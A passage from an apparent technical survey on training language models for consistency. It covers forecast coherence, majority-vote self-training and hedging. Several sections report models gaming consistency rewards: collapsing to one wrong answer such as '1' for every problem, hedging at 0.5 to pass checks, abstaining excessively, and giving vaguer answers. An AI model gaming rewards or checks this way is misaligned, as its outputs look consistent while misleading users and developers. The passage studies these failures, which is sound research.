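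Let g be the coherent forecast nearest to f. Because the set is convex, the lines from g to f and from g to any world w meet at a right angle or a wider one. (At a narrower angle, a small step from g towards w would get closer to f, and g would not be the nearest point.) For such an angle, Pythagoras' theorem becomes an inequality:

|w − f|² ≥ |w − g|² + |f − g|²

So in every world, moving from f to g improves the total score by at least the squared distance moved.

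In the opening example, the forecaster gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. The possible worlds are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the line between them. The coherent forecast nearest to (0.5, 0.6) is (0.45, 0.55).

| | Score of (0.5, 0.6) | Score of (0.45, 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.5² + 0.6² = 0.61 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 |
| The event does not happen | 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41 | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 |

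The improvement is 0.005 whether or not the event happens, so a forecaster can get it without knowing the outcome. It equals the squared distance moved, 0.05² + 0.05². *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) concludes that submitting an incoherent forecast is never advantageous. The arbitrage metric measures the same kind of improvement for the logarithmic score, since the bettor's guaranteed profit is the amount by which the corrected prices outscore the original ones.

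Correcting for negation can make GPT-4o-mini less accurate because the theorem concerns the total error over all the questions in the group, which can fall even when one answer gets worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a forecaster gives an election candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1 per cent and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5 per cent. These forecasts are inconsistent because a win by at least 5 per cent is also a win by at least 1 per cent. The nearest consistent forecast is 0.45 for both. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the correction makes the first forecast worse, although it was exactly right. The total squared error still falls from 0.04 to 0.025 because the second forecast improves by more.

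Paleka and colleagues scored accuracy only on the original questions. When the program corrected an answer against its negation, the score therefore included any damage to the original answer but not any gain on the negated one. This would explain the worse Brier scores if GPT-4o-mini was better at ordinary questions than at negated ones. Yuan and colleagues found signs of such a difference in another forecaster. Their best method improved that forecaster's Brier score by 9.3 per cent on original questions and by 20 per cent on their negations, which suggests that its answers to the negations were worse to start with.

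That forecaster was GPT-5.1 with web search. Yuan and colleagues tested it on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated benchmark, and compared several ways of making its answers consistent. The table shows changes relative to the uncorrected forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements. Violations are cases where the probabilities of an event and its negation, or of a full list of alternatives, don't sum to 1.

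| Method | Brier score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Use a language model without fine-tuning to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten runs on each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Fine-tune a model to reconcile the forecasts | −9.3% | −86% |

The methods that removed every violation did not improve accuracy the most, which suggests that accuracy does not simply come from consistency. Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts brought a modest gain, and the other method made the forecasts worse. Averaging ten runs left more than half of the violations in place but improved accuracy more than twice as much as the nearest correction. The fine-tuned model did best because it was also given the reasoning behind each forecast and could compare the support for conflicting answers. Without that reasoning, its improvement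 shrank to 2.7 per cent, about what the nearest correction achieves without training. Inconsistencies therefore seem most useful for identifying forecasts that need to be reconsidered.

### What training can reach instead

The guarantee applies only to the nearest coherent forecast (and a few close neighbours), but a consistency reward is the same for all coherent forecasts. Replacing (0.5, 0.6) with (0, 1), for instance, removes the violation. The new pair scores a perfect 0 if the event doesn't happen, but if it does, the score is 1² + 1² = 2, more than three times as bad as the 0.61 of the original pair. The change improves the expected score only if the true probability of the event is below about 0.23.

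Very few coherent pairs are guaranteed to score better than (0.5, 0.6). A coherent pair has the form (a, 1 − a), and its total score is 2(1 − a)² if the event happens and 2a² if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and (0.5, 0.6) scores 0.61 and 0.41 in those two cases. To beat it in both, a must lie between about 0.448 and 0.453, a band covering half a per cent of the range from 0 to 1. Outside that band, whether the new pair is better depends on what happens. The theorem also gives no basis for choosing among coherent pairs, because Predd and colleagues also proved that no coherent forecast does at least as well as another in every world.

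If training could adjust the two probabilities without affecting other answers, small steps to reduce the squared violation (a + b − 1)² would lower both by equal amounts, moving them straight from (0.5, 0.6) to the nearest consistent pair, (0.45, 0.55). But training adjusts parameters that all of a model's answers share, so a change that repairs one pair also shifts thousands of other answers. The easiest way to repair all the pairs together may be a general tendency, such as extreme confidence, that moves many of them far from the nearest correction.

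In a small experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Dragonevskiy found that penalising inconsistency reduced it but also lowered accuracy. The training rewarded correct yes-or-no answers about facts. It penalised the model when its probabilities for a statement and its negation didn't sum to 1, and when it answered the same question differently in different formats. A control model was trained on the facts alone. In four runs with the penalty, the median negation violation fell from 0.237 to 0.003. Accuracy on new facts averaged 79 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for the control, and accuracy on questions that needed a short chain of reasoning averaged 70 per cent, compared with 95 per cent.

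The runs differed in ways the averages don't show. One matched the control's accuracy and was almost perfectly consistent, while two others fell to chance on the reasoning questions. Dragonevskiy found that runs failed in two ways. Some models gave 0.5 to everything, and others gave extreme answers that agreed with one another but no longer matched the truth. The penalty didn't distinguish these failures from the good outcome.

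A further experiment added a Brier score on statements whose truth was known, used a weaker penalty, and kept the best saved version of each model, judged partly on accuracy. The negation violation fell to 0.0015, and accuracy on facts was 85 per cent, slightly above the control's 83. Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. Four runs with the original, stronger penalty also kept their accuracy, so the weaker penalty can't be the whole reason for the improvement. The 7-billion-parameter model was less stable under the same settings, and one of its four runs fell to about chance accuracy on the facts. The models were small and the runs few, but they show that the same consistency penalty can produce either a good model or a useless one.

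Yuan and colleagues built a similar safeguard into their best method. Its training objective gave roughly equal weight to the Brier score against known outcomes, consistency, and closeness to the original forecasts. The closeness term makes something like the nearest correction more likely, while the Brier score favours a bigger change where the outcomes justify one. Because they trained on all three together, the 9.3 per cent improvement is not evidence that consistency training alone would have helped.

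### Reward models that favour consistency

A developer can train for consistency without choosing it as a target. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied reward models whose scores estimate how likely a solution to a mathematics problem is to be correct. Deleting the problem from the input changed the scores little. Changing the numbers in the problem, pairing the solution with a different problem, or removing steps from the solution changed them more.

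They also had the reward models choose among several solutions from the same language model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four test sets, for a Qwen model with 16 solutions per problem and a much weaker Llama model with eight.

| What the reward model saw | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Llama, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Problem and solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
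| Solution only | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Solution with the wrong problem | 65.4 | 24.0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions more on whether they are coherent than on whether they follow from the problem. They use "consistency" to mean the fit between the steps of one solution, and between the solution and the problem, whereas a consistency check compares answers to separate questions. The same worry applies, though, because steps can fit together perfectly and still answer the wrong question.

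The paper's title overstates its evidence. A worked solution usually repeats the important numbers from the problem, so even a careful human marker could often grade it without seeing the problem. With the Llama model, deleting the problem reduced the gain from selection over the baseline from 10.4 points to 7.4. The drop to 24.0 with the wrong problem also shows that the reward model used the problem when it had one.

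Still, this kind of reward model would probably give too high a score to a solution that starts from a misreading of the problem but has no errors after that. Selecting from ordinary solutions seldom exposes this weakness, because most consistent solutions are also correct. Consistent forecasters tend to be accurate for the same reason, which is that a model good enough to be consistent is usually good enough to be right. Training a model to maximize the reward could weaken that link by teaching it to write consistent solutions to problems it can't solve. Xu and colleagues did not train any models on these rewards, so they did not test how often this happens.

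## How training on agreement produces consistent errors

Some developers deliberately train for consistency, and the most studied method is reinforcement learning on agreement. The model answers the same question many times, and the training process rewards answers that match. This method uses the simplest consistency relation, which is that a question with one correct answer should get the same answer every time. Early in training, it often works about as well as training on correct answers. In several experiments, though, the model ended up giving one wrong answer to every question.

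### One step on one question

The usual form is the majority-vote reward. For each question, the model samples a group of answers, often 16 or 32, and the training process finds the most common one. A response y then earns

r(y) = 1 if its final answer is the most common one in the group, and 0 otherwise.

The training process subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward to get that response's advantage. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the reasoning before it has no direct effect.

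The arithmetic is easier with a smoother version, the agreement reward, which is the probability that another sample would give the same answer. If the model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, the reward for answer i is pᵢ and the average reward is Σp², the sum of the squared probabilities. The advantage is therefore

Aᵢ = pᵢ − Σp²

Suppose a model gives three answers to a question with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average reward is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The table shows the advantages and what happens if each training step multiplies every probability by the exponential of its advantage, then rescales them to sum to 1. (Real training takes much smaller steps.)

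| Answer | Probability | Advantage | After one step | After five steps | After eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | +0.12 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.994 |
| B | 0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| C | 0.20 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

If B is the correct answer, training has almost eliminated it. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so it would be the same if A were correct. The majority-vote reward favors A even more strongly. In a large group, A wins every vote, so the advantages are +0.5 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. Once all the samples agree, every advantage is zero and the question no longer affects training, whether the answer is right or wrong.

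On this account, agreement training can only turn a model's most common answer into its only answer. Suppose a model is right in half of its samples, but its most common answer is right on 70 per cent of questions. Training would raise its accuracy from 50 to 70 per cent, but it would then give the same wrong answer to each of the other questions every time, so asking again would no longer expose the errors. Real results can be better or worse than this account predicts, because the model uses the same parameters for every question.

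### Early gains and later collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the majority-vote reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised for mathematics. Each training step used 16 problems, with 32 sampled answers for each. They trained separate copies of the model on three sets of problems and tested them on competition problems that were in none of the sets.

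On two of the collections, the model peaked at about the same accuracy as a model trained on the correct answers. On the third, a harder set of about 17,400 problems called DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about twice the untrained model's level, and then collapsed. The model trained on the correct answers kept improving past that point.

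The majority-vote reward jumped as accuracy collapsed. By step 1,200 the model was writing a few incoherent words and then answering 1 to every problem. In one problem, the model had to count the positive perfect squares below 2,023 that are divisible by 5. The correct answer is 8, but all the samples agreed on 1, so they all earned the full reward.

A model can earn the full reward by giving any fixed answer to each question, but answering 1 to everything is a single habit and much easier to learn than solving thousands of hard problems. Shafayat and colleagues expect collapse when the habit is easier to learn than the task, and their other results fit this. On an easier collection, collapse came only after more than two passes through the data. When they trained on the easiest third of DAPO, they saw no collapse in three passes, and the model did about as well as one trained on the correct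 answers to the full set. They could identify the easy problems without labels, by how often the model's samples agreed. However, the reward on those problems soon reached about 0.9, which left little to learn from, and they accept that longer training could still end in collapse.

Shafayat and colleagues could also avoid the collapse by stopping training early. They needed correct answers to 1 per cent of DAPO, or about 170 problems, to find when accuracy peaked. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a developer might use labelled problems from one field to decide when to stop training in another. However, all their test sets were competition mathematics, so they did not test this.

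A model can collapse while it is still able to solve the problems. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, on science questions with the majority-vote reward. It improved for a time, then collapsed after about 500 steps. When asked at step 846 how to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength, it correctly calculated that this takes 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula, τ₀/k, for the top speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against friction proportional to its speed, but again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because every sample had answered 0. A check that compared only the final answers would find perfect agreement, even though the error is obvious from the reasoning.

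Whether the majority-vote reward works also depends on what the model learned beforehand. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, only models specialised for mathematics gained from it without collapsing. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics even as its reward rose. Its base version could benefit only after they fine-tuned it on 43,500 mathematics problems with the reasoning written out. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not help. They argue that training on weak rewards works for models whose reasoning supports their answers, and fails for models that reach answers in other ways.

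Agreement can also rise more than accuracy without any collapse. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained and tested Qwen2.5-7B on the same questions from three mathematics tests. On AIME 2024, the hardest of the three, the share of samples giving the majority answer rose much faster under the majority-vote reward than under true labels. Under the majority-vote reward, this share reached its ceiling around step 125, and accuracy levelled off at about the same time. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

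| Test | Before training | Majority vote | True labels | Majority-vote gain as a share of true-label gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5 | 22.1 | 62.7 | 26% |
| AMC | 33.1 | 52.3 | 82.6 | 39% |
| MATH-500 | 59.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 67% |

The true-label results are upper bounds, because a model trained on the answers to its own test can memorize some of them. Even so, majority vote achieved least on the hardest test, where the most common answer is most often wrong. Yang and colleagues tried to correct this by weighting votes by the model's confidence and reducing the updates from questions with very few distinct answers. The version that worked best on AIME added 1.5 points there, but most of the gap remained.

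### How wrong votes can cancel

Training sometimes corrects a wrong majority answer, although the single-question account predicts that it will stay wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the majority-vote reward and tested it on 134 of the hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which were in the training data. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. Far fewer answers changed from right to wrong.

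Wilson and colleagues attribute this to training adjusting the model for a whole batch of questions at once. Each update adds up the changes computed for each question and applies the total to parameters that all the questions share. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answers to it. The majority was wrong on 76 questions in the first batch, but they estimate that the update still made correct answers more likely on 82 per cent of those questions.

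An update is a list of changes, one for each parameter, so it can be treated as an arrow with a length and a direction. Let G_true be the update that true labels would produce on a batch, and G_vote the update from majority votes on the same responses. Wilson and colleagues split the second into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − β) G_true + E

Here β is the fraction of the true update that is missing. This shrinkage does little harm, because it only makes the step shorter. E is misdirection, the part of the update at right angles to G_true, which moves the model in a direction the true labels would not.

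The size of E depends on how the errors from different questions add up. Suppose B arrows have a typical length s, and let ρ be their average alignment, which is 0 if their directions are unrelated and 1 if the arrows are identical. The length of their sum is given by

|v₁ + … + v_B|² = B s² (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

The sum grows only as the square root of B if ρ is zero, as in a random walk, but for large batches it grows in proportion to B if ρ is positive. True-label updates share a direction, since learning to reason better helps on many questions at once. Their sum therefore outgrows the errors as the batch gets larger, if the errors share no direction.

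Let ε be the fraction of questions with a wrong majority, ρₑ the alignment of the errors and ρ_g the alignment of the true updates. If errors and true updates have the same typical length, the relative size of the misdirection is

(|E| / |G_true|)² = ε (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

The next table shows the result when 30 per cent of the majorities are wrong and ρ_g is 0.022, a value that Wilson and colleagues measured. Scattered errors have an alignment of zero, while shared errors here are as aligned with one another as the true updates are.

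| Questions in the batch | Misdirection, scattered errors | Misdirection, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 2,560 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 25,600 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

As the batch grows, misdirection from scattered errors shrinks toward zero, however many votes are wrong, but misdirection from shared errors never falls below ε√(ρₑ/ρ_g), which is 0.30 in this case.

Wilson and colleagues found that the errors were scattered. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the true updates had an alignment of up to 0.022, while the errors had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward. They also estimated the cosine between the two updates after removing the noise from the choice of questions. A cosine of 1 means the updates point in exactly the same direction. The estimate was 1, within its margin of error, on all five Qwen and Llama models they tested.

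They then corrupted true labels in two ways. In one version, they flipped labels at random. In the other, they flipped about as many labels but applied the same rule to every question, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones correct.

| Labels flipped | Cosine with the true update, random flips | Cosine with the true update, flips by rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
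| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

When 30 per cent of labels were flipped, random flips left the update's direction intact, while flips by a shared rule made the update point away from the truth. Both kinds of flips produced nearly the same number of wrong labels, so the difference must come from how the errors relate to one another. Estimates slightly above 1 come from sampling error.

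An experiment by Rahman and colleagues partly supports this. On a chosen share of questions, they replaced the correct answer with the model's most common wrong answer, which is the label a mistaken vote would supply. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent of the labels wrong. Llama models on the same subjects, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, did worse once half the labels were wrong. The Qwen results may be a poor guide to other models, since Qwen models can improve even on rewards unrelated to correctness.

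### Why true labels still win

In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, training on majority votes improved the model less than training on true labels, although the two should end in about the same place if their updates point the same way. After 20 steps, majority-vote training had raised the accuracy of a single answer on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, about 90 per cent of the 26.2-point gain from true labels. But it had raised the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 by only 2.6 points, about a quarter of the 9.9-point gain from true labels. Majority-vote training mostly taught the model to give its majority answer at the first attempt, as the single-question account predicts.

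The wrong answers also became more consistent. At the start, the average majority-vote reward on the training questions was 9 points higher than accuracy. This gap grew to 15 points with training on majority votes but stayed at 9 or 10 with training on true labels.

Wilson and colleagues doubled the batch size, which did not clearly help, so they conclude that misdirection within single steps can't be the cause. Small errors may instead build up across steps. Over nine steps, the errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the true updates. A cosine of 0.03 is enough to make the errors accumulate slightly faster than a random walk.

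Another possible cause is the set of questions left out of the comparison. If the samples for a question are all right or all wrong, true labels reward them equally and produce no update, so Wilson and colleagues dropped 92 of the 256 questions in the main batch. On the hardest questions, where the samples are all wrong but differ, majority vote still rewards the most common wrong answer, and its entire update is error. The cosine of 1 therefore describes only questions with both right and wrong samples, while the actual training runs also included the others.

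The runs may also have been too short to show a collapse. They used 5,120 questions (20 steps of 256), whereas Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked on DAPO after seeing between 6,400 and 9,600. The comparison is rough because the models and data differ, but Wilson and colleagues report that the randomness of their model's outputs rose sharply after step 15, a phase they did not analyse.

The two results may be compatible. Early in training, wrong majorities are mostly unrelated mistakes, so their effects on the model cancel. If one answer, such as 1, starts winning the vote on many different questions, those votes all push the model towards answering 1 more often. The next round of votes then contains more of these shared errors, and a larger batch no longer cancels them. No experiment has yet tracked how errors align during a collapse, so this remains a conjecture.

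Using the untrained model's votes as labels throughout training would break this loop, because the labels would not change with the model. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. However, Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced much less of the true update.

### Keeping the other answers alive

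Developers can also try to prevent collapse by rewarding exploration, which here means anything that keeps a model's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how strong this reward has to be. They began with a single question that has n possible answers, the agreement reward, and a term of strength c that pulls every answer towards the same probability, 1/n. The combined push on answer i is

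pᵢ(pᵢ − Σp²) + c(1/n − pᵢ)

Suppose one answer leads with probability M and the others share the rest equally. Setting the push to zero gives the points where the two forces balance:

c = n/(n − 1) · M(1 − M)

The right-hand side equals 1/n when all n answers are equally likely and peaks at n/(4(n − 1)) when the most likely answer has probability 1/2. These two values, 0.10 and 0.28 for ten possible answers, separate three regimes.

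| Strength of exploration | Where training ends |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | One answer dominates |
| From 0.10 to 0.28 | Depends on the starting probabilities |
| Above 0.28 | All ten answers are equally likely |

In the middle regime, collapse is easiest to prevent early. If the leading answer starts at a probability of 0.2 and the others are equal, an exploration strength of 0.18 is enough, but if it starts at 0.3, the strength must be 0.23. The majority-vote reward requires more exploration than the agreement reward. With ten answers and groups of 16 samples, its middle regime lies between strengths of 0.36 and 0.77. Raising the model's sampling temperature only changes how fast the model collapses.

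A more practical form of exploration is a bonus for rare answers. Hwang and Hwang gave each sample a bonus of c_b times −log(share), where the share is the fraction of the group that gave the same answer. Consider a group of G samples that has nearly collapsed, with G − 1 giving the leading answer and one giving another. The leading answer earns a majority-vote reward of 1 and the other earns 0. The bonus favours the rare answer by

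c_b [log G − log(G/(G − 1))] = c_b log(G − 1)

The rare answer scores higher only if the bonus is stronger than 1/log(G − 1), which is 0.514 when the group size G is 8.

The effect of a bonus also depends on when the training program adds it. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, divides the advantages in each group by the standard deviation of the rewards. When seven of eight samples agree, this division roughly triples the gap between the advantages of the leading answer and the other answer. The division also scales up a bonus added beforehand, but a bonus added afterwards would have to be about three times as strong to undo a collapse.

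Hwang and Hwang tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems from MATH-500 for 200 steps. They chose the problems so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them, which makes the test harsher than usual. Without a bonus, 66 to 79 per cent of the problems they tracked collapsed, with at least 95 per cent of the samples giving one answer. With a bonus of 0.6 added before the division, at most 2 per cent collapsed. The same bonus added after the division prevented almost no collapses. The measured threshold for a bonus added before the division was between 0.45 and 0.6, as predicted.

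Preventing collapse came at a cost in accuracy.

| Problems solved | Majority vote alone | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| By a single answer | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| By at least one of 32 answers | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| By the best of 32 answers, as judged by a reward model | 52.6% | 56.9% |

Before training, a single answer was right 35.4 per cent of the time, so adding the bonus erased nearly all of the improvement from majority vote. The bonus also made the correct answer appear more often among the samples, but this helps only if something can identify it. When a reward model selected the answer, both trained models did worse than the untrained one, which reached 60.3 per cent.

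Exploration cannot correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that if a method treats all answers alike, training on a single question never changes their ranking, so the leading answer stays in the lead. Exploration affects only how far ahead it gets. A different answer can overtake it only if training uses information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, such as a verifier's judgment.

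The proof covers one question at a time, so it does not rule out the corrections Wilson and colleagues observed, which came from other questions. But influence between questions can also do harm. In another of Hwang and Hwang's experiments, a model answered each of 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and under the agreement reward its answers to most of them settled on the same letter.

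### Scattered or shared errors

The case for agreement training therefore depends on whether a model's errors are scattered or shared. Wilson and colleagues found scattered errors in mathematics. This is plausible because a wrong answer can be almost any number, and an algebra mistake on one problem has little to do with a miscounted case on another.

Forecasting and other subjects where nobody can check the answers may be different. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so all wrong answers to it agree. A model can also have a bias that affects a whole class of questions. Suppose it underestimates how long construction takes, and a developer asks it whether each of a thousand projects will finish on schedule. The majority answer will be yes too often, and each time it is wrong, training will push the model toward predicting that projects finish on time. These errors resemble the flips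 made by a shared rule much more than the random flips. Wilson and colleagues expect agreement training to do worse in subjects with widespread misconceptions for the same reason, but they did not test any such subjects.

Shared errors matter less when they are rare. By the formula above, if 5 per cent of the majorities are wrong and their errors are as aligned as the true updates, misdirection in a large batch is only about 0.05. But these errors push the same way at every step, so a long training run can turn a mild bias into a fixed one.

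Before training, a developer could check for shared errors by measuring how closely errors align on questions with known answers, such as forecasts of events that have since happened. Low alignment would be a reason to trust the vote on similar questions that are still open. But measuring alignment requires true labels, so for questions that nobody can answer, a developer would have to assume that the errors are similarly scattered.

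## Hedged answers that pass the checks

A model can also pass a consistency check by hedging, because noncommittal answers rarely conflict with each other. If it answers 0.5 to every question, for example, its probabilities for an event and its negation always sum to 1, and its answers to paraphrases always match.

An answer of 0.5 is the right forecast for a fair coin and a sensible one for an election that looks tied. It is a hedge when the model gives it because it passes the consistency checks, regardless of what the model could have said about the question. We can't tell which it is from a single answer, and even measuring calibration may not help. If half the events in a test happen, a forecaster that always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. But its Brier score is 0.25 on every question, and a forecaster that knows something about the events should get a lower, and therefore better,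 score on average.

Consistency training favours hedging because real attempts at an answer are noisy. Suppose a model's answers to a question and to its negation each differ from the true probability by an independent error with mean zero and variance σ². The expected squared violation is then 2σ², while a model that always outputs 0.5 has no violation. The reward therefore penalises the noise in real attempts without rewarding the knowledge behind them.

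### A forecaster that always answers 50 per cent

Paleka and colleagues point out that forecasting 50 per cent for every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. Putting 0.5 into all ten of their relations gives seven passes and three failures. The last column gives the arbitrage violation, and a violation of 0.01 or more counts as a failure.

| Relation | With 0.5 everywhere | Result | Violation |
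|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Pass | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 0.5 = 0.5 | Pass | 0 |
| Consequence | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Pass | 0 |
| Conjunction | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Pass | 0 |
| Disjunction | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1 | Pass | 0 |
| And-or | 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 | Pass | 0 |
| Expected evidence | 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 | Pass | 0 |
| But-not | 0.5 ≠ 0.5 + 0.5 | Fail | 0.170 |
| Conditional | 0.5 × 0.5 ≠ 0.5 | Fail | 0.069 |
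| Chained conditional | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≠ 0.5 | Fail | 0.185 |

The constant answer's average violation over the ten relations is about 0.04, compared with 0.06 for o1-mini in the tests by Paleka and colleagues. On the checks built from platform questions, o1-mini failed about 46 per cent, whereas the constant answer would fail 30 per cent. A customer who chose between the two on consistency would choose the constant answer, although o1-mini was the better forecaster.

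Answering 0.5 to every question passes a check whenever some probability distribution gives 0.5 to every question in that check. For the conjunction check, such a distribution exists if A and B always happen together. For the expected-evidence check, one exists if B has no bearing on A. The conditional check covers A, B given A, and "A and B", so passing it would require both conditions at once. They are incompatible, so the constant answer fails. It also fails the but-not check, because A and "B but not A" can't both happen. If each has a probability of 0.5, "A or B" should have a probability of 1.

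No constant answer c passes all ten relations. Negation requires 2c = 1, so c must be 0.5, but the conditional relation requires c² = c, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. Always answering 0 passes nine relations and fails only negation.

A model can still pass all ten checks with a hedge that varies with the wording of the question. It treats each basic claim as an independent fair coin and answers 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B given A, 0.25 for "A and B", 0.75 for "A or B", 0.25 for "B but not A" and 0.125 for three claims together. These answers satisfy every relation exactly, yet the Brier score on the basic questions is still 0.25. The three relations that the constant fails therefore make a model account for words such as "and", "or" and "given", but they don't require it to know anything about the world. Similarly, a model that gives each of twenty election candidates a probability of 0.5 grossly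 violates the checks, but it can pass by lowering each to 0.05.

### Vague answers and abstentions

Answers in prose offer more ways to hedge. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy and, separately, whether it is dangerous. "It depends on the patient" is consistent with almost any answer to the other question. So is a vague claim such as "some doctors advise against it". The assistant can also say "I don't know" both times, which leaves nothing to compare.

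Abstention can be honest, and a reward can encourage the honest kind. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes giving a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, an attempt earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is better than abstaining when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. With λ = 100, which the paper suggests for medical diagnosis, it should answer only when it is more than 99 per cent likely to be right. In both cases, whether it abstains depends on what it knows. A reward for consistency alone keeps the penalty but gives no point for being right. If a contradiction scores −λ and everything else scores 0, an attempt can never score higher than an abstention, even when the model is very likely to be right.

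There is little direct evidence on how much models hedge under a consistency reward. A related result comes from *CLARity* (2025), which trains models to reason consistently. When a version of its reward matched answers against fixed text patterns, the model gave shorter responses in a set format, and its accuracy on validation questions dropped by 11.4 per cent. The model satisfied a consistency rule through the form of its answers, which resembles hedging but isn't quite the same.

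Rewards for factual accuracy have a similar weakness, because they penalise false claims but not the omission of true ones. Their effects are better documented. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write long answers, using an automatic checker that extracts each claim and looks for support on the web. They found that when they rewarded only the share of supported claims, the model could learn to write much shorter and less detailed answers. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It answered that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work "are not readily available", then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) also reports that answers shrank sharply within a few training steps when the reward depended only on whether claims were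 supported.

Models can learn to abstain too much in the same way. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. With a reward of −0.5, Granite-3.3-2B never abstained and got 49 per cent of the questions right. With a reward of 0.3, it abstained on every question. With the same reward of 0.3, Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41 per cent, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5 to 10.3 per cent. This drop accounts for about 22 of the 41 percentage points, so up to 19 points came from questions the model had been getting right. On open-ended questions the same training did little, because the models said "I don't know" too rarely at the start for training to reinforce it.

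*KARL* (2026) explains why such a collapse can be permanent. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, a group of samples for a hard question often contains only wrong answers and abstentions. The abstentions get a higher reward than the wrong answers, so training makes the model abstain more. Once every sample in a group is an abstention, the question no longer affects training, as with unanimous groups under the majority-vote reward.

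### A loss that penalises 50/50

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had to rule out the 50/50 answer when they used negation as a training target. They left the language model unchanged and trained a small probe on its internal activations, which outputs the probability that a statement is true. For a yes/no question, let p be the probe's probability for the statement that answers "yes" and q its probability for the statement that answers "no". The loss for that question, which training minimises, is

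L = (p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The left-hand term measures inconsistency, and the probe could bring it to zero by giving 0.5 to every statement. Burns and colleagues added the right-hand term to reward confidence. That term would not work alone either, since a probe that gave 0 to both statements would satisfy it.

| Probabilities (p, q) | Inconsistency | Lack of confidence | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
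| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The loss penalises justified doubt as heavily as a hedge. For a fair coin, (0.5, 0.5) is the correct answer, but it has the highest loss of any consistent pair. If an event has a true probability of 0.7, moving the forecast from 0.7 to 1 lowers this loss from 0.09 to 0 but worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30. The loss can also favour inconsistency. If a probe can't distinguish a statement from its negation and has to give both the same probability, the loss is lowest when that probability is 0.4.

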